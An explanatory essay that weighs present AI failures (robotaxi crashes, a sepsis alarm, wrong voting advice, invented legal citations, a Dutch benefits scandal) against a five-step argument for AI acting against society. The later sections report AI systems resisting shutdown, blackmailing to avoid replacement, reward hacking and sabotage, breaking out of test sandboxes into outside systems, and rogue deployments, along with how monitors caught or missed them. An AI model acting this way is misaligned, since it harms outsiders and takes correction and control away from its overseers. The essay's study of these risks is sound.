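At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by the end of June 2026. In January 2025 a Tesla going about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn. Another vehicle hit him less than a second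 later and drove off, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

A third death came after the count ended. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The national rate of 1.10 is well inside that interval, so we can't tell from deaths alone whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo says this too and publishes no separate comparison for deaths.

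Both deaths belong in the fleet's rate, even though neither Waymo seems to have caused the crash. If they were left out, the 3/r rule would put the fleet's rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles, exactly the national figure. But the national figure includes people who died because someone else ran into a careful driver, so excluding such deaths only for Waymo would make its cars look safer than they are.

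Even with every death included, the comparison is rough. The national rate covers rural highways as well as city streets. It also counts each death once, no matter how many vehicles were in the crash, while a fleet's count goes up whenever one of its cars was involved. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles on both sides of its own comparisons.

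### Checking Waymo's arithmetic

Waymo itself chose the human benchmark, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed papers and offers the data for download. The benchmark comes from police crash records for the same counties, weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because crash rates vary widely by location. The human rate of serious crashes in the San Francisco benchmark is about four times the rate in the Phoenix benchmark.

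*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, released it in July 2026. Until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 22% of them. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

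IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports larger differences between cities than Waymo does. Police-reportable crashes were reduced by 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, it did 4% worse than people. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, had said in a comment published by Waymo (2026) that consistency across locations supports the company's conclusions. That consistency partly depends on which crashes are counted. In June 2025, Waymo stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its website, explaining that severe outcomes measure safety more directly, though it still offers those figures for download (Waymo, 2025).

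The IIHS check isn't fully independent either. The researchers used mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and they read crash descriptions written mostly by the companies. They acknowledge that their coding was subjective, and they expect reading reports by hand to become unworkable as the fleets grow.

Another objection is that "average human drivers" includes drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. A related objection is that Waymo's new cars are being compared with old ones. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles, with the reinsurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this. It found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

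The largest gap in the data is probably freeway driving. Both Waymo and IIHS compare crashes on surface streets only, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. In one freeway crash that Waymo reported in February 2026, its car ended up across two lanes and then hit a sign on a stopped truck while trying to get off the road, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Even a crash comparison that included freeways would leave out the drives through closed lanes that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways, because the cars didn't hit anything.

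Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't include untouched vehicles. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. After a little over two minutes, an SUV tried to get around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI, a newsletter, called this one of the most dramatic crashes Waymo had reported in recent months, but the comparison excludes it because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo.

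That crash was one of 78 that Understanding AI examined from the seven months to mid-March 2026, all serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24 something ran into it from a different direction. Where Waymo had plausibly made a mistake, it had nearly always stopped in a bad place or for too long. In an earlier batch of 45 crashes, Understanding AI found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off.

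The Verge Today (2026) reported that some safety advocates have questioned how Waymo presents its technology to the public. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. That is a good reason not to apply the result to other roads, but it doesn't explain an 80% drop in injury crashes on the streets where Waymo drives.

Nobody outside Tesla can do this kind of check on its robotaxis. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but it doesn't publish the driverless mileage needed to turn those counts into a rate. Zero injury crashes might mean that the cars are very safe or that they have hardly driven. Tesla also redacts nearly everything of interest from its federal crash reports, including the account of what happened, whereas Waymo's reports describe who was in which lane and who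 hit whom.

### An average rate and the next failure

We can forecast roughly how many injury crashes Waymo will have on familiar city streets. If its weekly mileage and crash rate stay the same, the fleet will have between two and three a week in the cities it already serves. The forecast is less reliable in a new city, especially for severe crashes. Waymo had no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where average human drivers would be expected to have 1.2 over the same distance. But those human drivers would also have had a 30% chance of having none. The difference was clear sooner for less severe crashes, with Waymo having 86% fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers.

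We can't forecast what the next new kind of failure will be. Suppose some situation comes up once in a billion miles and kills someone every time. A fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without encountering it. If engineers learned of it and fixed it, the death rate would fall by only 0.1 per 100 million miles, which is too little to notice in the data. Yet a fleet ten times the size of Waymo's would encounter it about twice a year.

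The long tail of rare situations explains how robotaxis can have a good average safety record and still fail in absurd ways. Human drivers cause most of their harm through speeding, drink and inattention, and a robotaxi avoids many crashes by not doing those things. But it can still slow down for a flooded road and then fail to stop. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard but rolled onto his foot. Almost any human driver would then have moved the car, but it stayed there for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted it off.

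Whether present failures count as fixed therefore depends on the standard used. Waymo already injures fewer people than average drivers do on the city streets where it operates. But no number of miles driven can show that robotaxis will never fail where a person would have coped, because those miles include only situations that have already come up. Even an average injury rate requires past cases to count, so it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance of a society-wide disaster in the same way.

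## Other present failures that enter the comparison

People who want present failures fixed first are usually thinking of more than robotaxis. Their concerns include hospital software that misses sick patients, chatbots that give voters the wrong deadline, lawyers who cite cases that don't exist, and officials who accuse honest parents of fraud. Few of these failures have a record of use comparable to Waymo's mileage, so it is harder to tell how often they happen. In some cases, people caused more of the harm than the software did.

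### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis before staff do. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a tool that keeps updating a sepsis risk score for each patient. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a tool by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who goes on to develop sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Epic's own tests had given 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases,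 or 67%, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest why the first version did so much worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. The tool used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect it. The score could therefore rise after the doctor had acted, which would make the tool look accurate in a test without helping anyone on the ward. Epic had also checked the scores against nonclinical records of who had sepsis, which can differ from patients' actual condition. The tool also carried over poorly from one hospital to another, a case of distribution shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in outside tests ranged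 from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems and let each hospital tune the tool on its own past patients. This time the company's figures held up when Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's tests. The first version, running silently in the background, did worse at every site.

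Hospitals still need to monitor the new version closely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Even with the right threshold, between 74% and 87% of the patients the tool flagged did not have sepsis. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patients had no blood count in the first hour, which the tool needs to give a reliable score.

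By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first, a much weaker tool, three years after its replacement came out. Waymo, by contrast, can update every car in about two weeks.

Nobody knows how many patients the first version harmed, because a doctor may notice sepsis that the tool misses. The 2026 study was not designed to measure deaths either, so we know that the new version predicts sepsis better but not whether it saves more lives.

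### Voting advice from seven chatbots

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of what AI products tell voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by IFPG's founder, Gardner, reports that researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search about 63 close races, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

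In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could make someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave a wrong or outdated fact in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. On the questions asked in both languages, 32% of Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of English attempts.

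NPR brought the test to a national audience in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG did part of its research through the developer interface. IFPG said it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had "made improvements" to Copilot's election answers. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which collects these replies, mentions no competing error rate from either company.

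The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) got similar results in a separate test. Its report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated. ISD treats all of these as potentially misleading, so the 12% is more comparable to IFPG's 13.9% than to IFPG's 5.9%. The most accurate model, GPT-5.5, gave a correct and complete answer 89% of the time. Muse Spark did so 61% of the time and twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4, a day late.

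Both tests evaluated chatbots' answers, so they couldn't show how many people missed their chance to vote as a result. Most voters may have checked the date elsewhere or already known it. People also use some chatbots far more than others, so the average error rate across seven products isn't the rate a typical voter encounters.

### Cases that never existed

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" he wrote in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) calls made-up decisions the best-known kind of AI mistake in legal work.

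Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which a court dealt with material that AI had invented. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, Hicks notes. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth, but more than five weeks of it remained and recent cases may take time to reach him.

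Charlotin started the database to find out whether invented citations were a serious problem, and has concluded that they are not a major one. He credits their decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, this present failure is shrinking as the technology improves.

His count includes only cases in which a court noticed the invention. Invented citations are easy to notice because anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. Hicks also warns of arguments that rest on real cases but subtly hurt the client. An opponent has good reason to expose a fake case but little reason to point out that the other side has argued badly. The count could therefore keep falling while these errors become more common.

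### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately in their own state courts but used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. They say ChatGPT then fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and coached people to kill themselves or attack others. The states are suing mainly under consumer protection law, which forbids companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about the danger. The cases may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms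 Teens* (2026).

The states have yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The watchdog group Common Sense Media replied that some of the new protections don't work as intended. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, and that the people who were harmed were in crisis before they opened it.

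That last argument is hard to settle from individual cases. The states say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the US chatbot market. With that many users, some would harm themselves in any month even if they didn't use a chatbot. To tell whether ChatGPT raises the risk, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, just as judging Waymo's safety requires comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers on the same streets. A court can decide what happened to one person without that comparison, but a series of such decisions can't establish the overall rate of harm.

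The complaints also raise both of the concerns that people usually set against each other. Besides the harm to teenagers, the states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue AI agents that hacked into other companies, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they share human values. California followed in November with a suit over deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public, according to the Associated Press's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

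### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps working parents pay for childcare, giving them the money in advance and checking afterward whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* explained that the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. The officials reviewing an application could not see why its score was high.

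The steps that followed did not depend on the model. Officials applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who had lost a receipt or left a small part of the fees unpaid could be made to repay the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare.

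A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the number rose as more came forward. The state has paid compensation, but it can't give back a lost home or the years spent in debt. Authorities also took more than a thousand children from affected families into care, though how many of those removals were related to the debts is disputed.

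A better model would not have prevented most of this, because the model helped choose which parents officials checked, while people set the penalty for a missing receipt. Even if the model had ignored nationality and picked out only parents who had made mistakes in their paperwork, the rule would still have ruined those parents.

### What can be counted, and what can be undone

The cases look less alike when we compare whether anyone can count the harm, whether anyone can undo it, whether a reliability failure or a human choice caused it, and how many people it affects at once.

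| Case | Can anyone count the harm? | Can anyone undo it? | Reliability failure or human choice? | How many people at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis tool | Missed cases, yes; deaths that resulted, no | Not once a patient has died | Reliability failure, in a tool that hospitals often adopt without testing it locally | Patients in hundreds of hospitals |
| Voting answers | Wrong answers, yes; lost votes, no | Only before the deadline | Reliability failure | Potentially everyone who asks the same question |
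| Invented citations | Yes, where a court notices | Often, if someone catches them early | Reliability failure, plus a person who didn't check | Usually the parties to one case |
| ChatGPT and its users (alleged) | Single cases, yes; the overall effect, not yet | Not a death | Choice by the company, according to the states | One user at a time, among a very large number |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Debts, yes; wrecked lives, only roughly | The money, yes; the years, no | Mostly choice by officials and lawmakers | Tens of thousands of families |

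Robotaxi crashes would do well on the first question, which makes them an unusually convenient example of a present failure. In the sepsis and voting cases, researchers can count the software's mistakes but lose track of what happened to people afterward, so calling a harm "present" tells us little about whether anyone has measured it.

The answer to the third question affects what would count as a fix. Epic improved its tool by changing its inputs and tuning it for each hospital. For the Dutch parents, the remedy was a fairer rule and officials willing to hear an explanation. The OpenAI suits are harder to classify. If the states are right, ChatGPT's agreeableness was a design decision. But training could also have made ChatGPT flatter users when nobody at OpenAI wanted it to, which would be closer to misalignment than to the Epic or Dutch failures.

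### Harm on the scale of a society

The last column also weakens the idea that only future harms are large. The Dutch case involved one benefit in a country of about 17 million people, yet it brought down a government. The harm required only a risk score, a harsh rule and courts that were slow to object, not advanced AI or a system with a goal of its own.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly one adult in five, search for information with them, according to a Pew survey that Bot Mutiny cites. A chatbot can repeat the wrong registration deadline across a whole state until someone corrects it, while a clerk who misremembers the date misleads only the people at one counter. Most of these errors do little harm individually, but a few hundred of them might still decide a close election, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

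Some of the harms people fear most from present AI are much harder to measure than a factual error such as a wrong date. One is a general loss of trust, in which people see so many convincing fakes and confident errors that they stop believing accurate news, official notices or one another. Annual surveys can track trust in the press or the government, but trust also falls because of scandals, recessions and party politics, and there is no otherwise identical country without AI to compare with.

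Researchers can test small parts of the worry. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to see whether politicians gain by dismissing a true scandal as fake. Doing so helped them when people had read about the scandal in text, but not when they had seen it on video. This is useful evidence about one way lying could become easier, though it doesn't measure how much trust a whole society has lost. The UK's AI Security Institute noted in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that there had been "little empirical evidence" for or against the narrower fear that chatbots misinform voters, and ran its own study to help fill the gap.

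Loss of trust is easier to study than the long-range concern in one respect, because its supposed causes already exist and researchers can experiment with them. But neither has a count of past cases from which to calculate a rate, so anyone who dismisses the long-range concern only because nobody can measure it would have to dismiss loss of trust too.

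## How AI systems could come to act against human welfare across a society

No society has ever lost control of an AI system, so the long-range concern rests on an argument about how it could happen. The argument is a chain of five links:

1. Training gives a system an aim that differs from the one its makers intended.
2. The system can plan and act over long periods.
3. It has access to money, code, infrastructure or research.
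4. People don't notice what it is doing, or can't reverse it, in time.
5. The harm reaches a whole society.

A skeptic needs to refute only one step in the argument, but the steps aren't independent. A more capable system can plan further ahead, gets wider access because it is more useful, and is harder to supervise, so one technical advance can make several steps more likely.

### An aim nobody chose

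To build a model, developers start with a network that has learned to predict text, give it tasks, score the results, and adjust the network's internal numbers so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. They don't write the model's aims into it directly. The score depends on behavior, so two different aims that would produce the same behavior in training would get the same score.

An AI system can learn to act competently toward the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this with a simple video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skillfully.

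The score used to train a model can also be wrong. A model that earns points for passing software tests may find a way to fake a pass, which researchers call reward hacking. In a laboratory experiment described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks prevented most of this wider misbehavior.

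An essay in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, rejects this link. It describes current models as statistical predictors that cannot decide to harm anyone because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. That may be true, but the chain doesn't require desires in this sense. A chess program has none, yet it heads for checkmate from almost any position and gets around most of what its opponent does to stop it. A system that steers toward a bad outcome poses the same problem for people whether or not it has a mind.

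### Why staying switched on serves so many aims

The unintended aim doesn't have to involve hostility to people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off on the way. Staying switched on is useful for most tasks, as are money, computing power and spare copies. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final aims lead to the same intermediate steps.

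Suppose a system could end up in any of ten final states. One is being switched off, and the system can reach the other nine only by staying on. If we know nothing about its aim, and so treat each state as equally likely to serve that aim best, there is a nine in ten chance that staying on is the better choice. With n states that require staying on, the chance is n/(n + 1). Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

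Critics of this result rightly point out that training doesn't pick aims at random. Developers train models to accept correction, and if that works, the models' aims will favor being switched off on request over the other nine states.

Resistance can also fail. Let V be what the system's aim gains if resistance succeeds, c what it loses if resistance fails, and p the chance of success. Resisting pays only if

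pV > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(V + c).

If the possible gain and loss are equal, an AI system does better to resist only if its chance of success is above 50%. A system with a 1% chance would therefore do better to cooperate, while the same aim would favor resisting at 90%. This makes good behavior by weak systems poor evidence of how strong ones will behave. It is also why containing and monitoring a model helps when nobody can verify its aims, since both keep its chance of success low.

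In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the research group Palisade gave models a series of easy math problems on a computer and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down before they finished. The models could edit the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 interfered with it in 79 of 100 runs. When o3 was told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

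In training, o3 had probably learned to get past obstacles to finishing a problem, and a shutdown was such an obstacle. Nothing in these runs suggests that it valued its own survival, and the argument about coffee doesn't require that it did. The clear instruction removed most of the interference, which is encouraging, but o3 still interfered in 7% of runs, which is a high failure rate for an off switch.

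### Staged tests and real systems

Many people find such tests contrived. The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues had models manage email at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

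The inbox resembled the plot of a thriller, and the researchers had deliberately closed off milder options and put the blackmail material in plain view, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction may have just continued the story. Lynch and colleagues tried to check this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only continuing a story, although a model's statement about what it believes isn't firm evidence. The researchers also wrote that they knew of no such behavior in real use.

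The events of 2026 make the objection harder to sustain, because models affected people who had no part in any experiment. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, an exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate comes from a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards, so we can't apply it to ordinary use.

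Four earlier incidents are more ambiguous. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a security test. The model had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the testing partner had connected it to the open internet by mistake. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, blaming such incidents on the faulty test setup and not on the models' goals. This explanation has some merit, because a model asked to break into systems it has been told are fake is partly doing what it was asked. These cases therefore look more like reliability failures than the British ones do. Even so, one false statement in the instructions was enough to let the model attack systems belonging to uninvolved outsiders.

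Incidents this serious seem to be very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach an outside system, so four in 481 million doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it can. Meta also disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a similar mistake by a testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

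### Projects that last for weeks

An unintended aim does limited damage if the system answers one question and stops. The second link requires a system that can keep working toward a goal for days or weeks, recover from setbacks and try another approach.

Companies are building this ability deliberately because customers will pay for it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) discusses a model trained for long tasks that some OpenAI staff had used. The model's persistence let it solve hard, open-ended problems, but also gave it more chances to take actions nobody wanted. It failed in new ways that OpenAI's checks before deployment had not caught, and the company paused access while it built new tests. OpenAI faced the same trade-off in September, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*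 (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

METR, an organization that tests the abilities and safety of AI models, provides the best outside measurements. Its June progress report, METR (2026), noted that AI agents could recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take a person weeks. But these tasks have a clear goal, which is to make the copy behave like the original. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

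By that measure, the second link was only partly in place in mid-2026. A system that misjudges what matters in a research project would presumably also misjudge a takeover, which involves far more unknowns and people working against it. But newer models have come out since June, and long-range planning is one of the abilities companies are trying hardest to improve.

### What AI systems can reach

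The third link is less speculative because people are giving AI systems access for ordinary business reasons. An agent that fixes software needs permission to change it, and one that buys supplies needs a budget.

AI systems' access to AI research matters most to the argument. A misaligned system that helps train its successor could pass on its aim or weaken the tests meant to detect it. According to a list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

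For a month in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether the AI agents working in these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

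The conclusion that a small rogue deployment was plausible doesn't mean that one took place. METR also acknowledges that the companies could withdraw without anyone being told, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. Both would tend to make its published account milder, so they give little reason to think that METR exaggerated.

### OpenAI's September pause

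The fourth link is timing. People can recover from serious mistakes with AI if they notice them early and can still undo the damage.

In September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Nobody had designed a scenario to tempt the model into misbehaving. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

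OpenAI had also paused for two weeks in August after an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack. After that pause, OpenAI introduced monitoring designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff were to stop the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, Fortune (2026) reported. The September breach came about a month later. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

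Skeptics can fairly cite the pause as evidence against the fourth link. OpenAI noticed the problem, stopped and changed its safeguards, even though pausing is a considerable setback for a company racing its competitors. But the measures it adopted in August did not prevent the breach in September. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

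People don't always notice such incidents quickly. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Quickly switching off a model also can't reverse everything it has done. The shutdown stops its next action, but doesn't recall a message someone has already read or delete a copy on another company's computers.

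### A low risk that depends on limited ability

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

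In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers make it larger, or models might recognize tests more often than the company realizes.

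Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

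The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change.

Both sides of the dispute over whether these concerns are premature can use this result. The people best placed to check agree that the models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the risk is low mostly because the models can't do enough, and companies are spending enormous sums to make them more capable. Each improvement therefore makes the result less reassuring. If the risk were low because alignment training worked, a better model trained in the same way might be just as safe. In a second review, of the risks from automated research, METR again judged the danger from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early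 warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

### From a rogue system to a harmed society

If the first four links hold, a capable system with an unintended aim is acting where nobody can stop it. Gary Marcus writes that even if superintelligent machines were trying to take over and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction weak. He also thinks such writers underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

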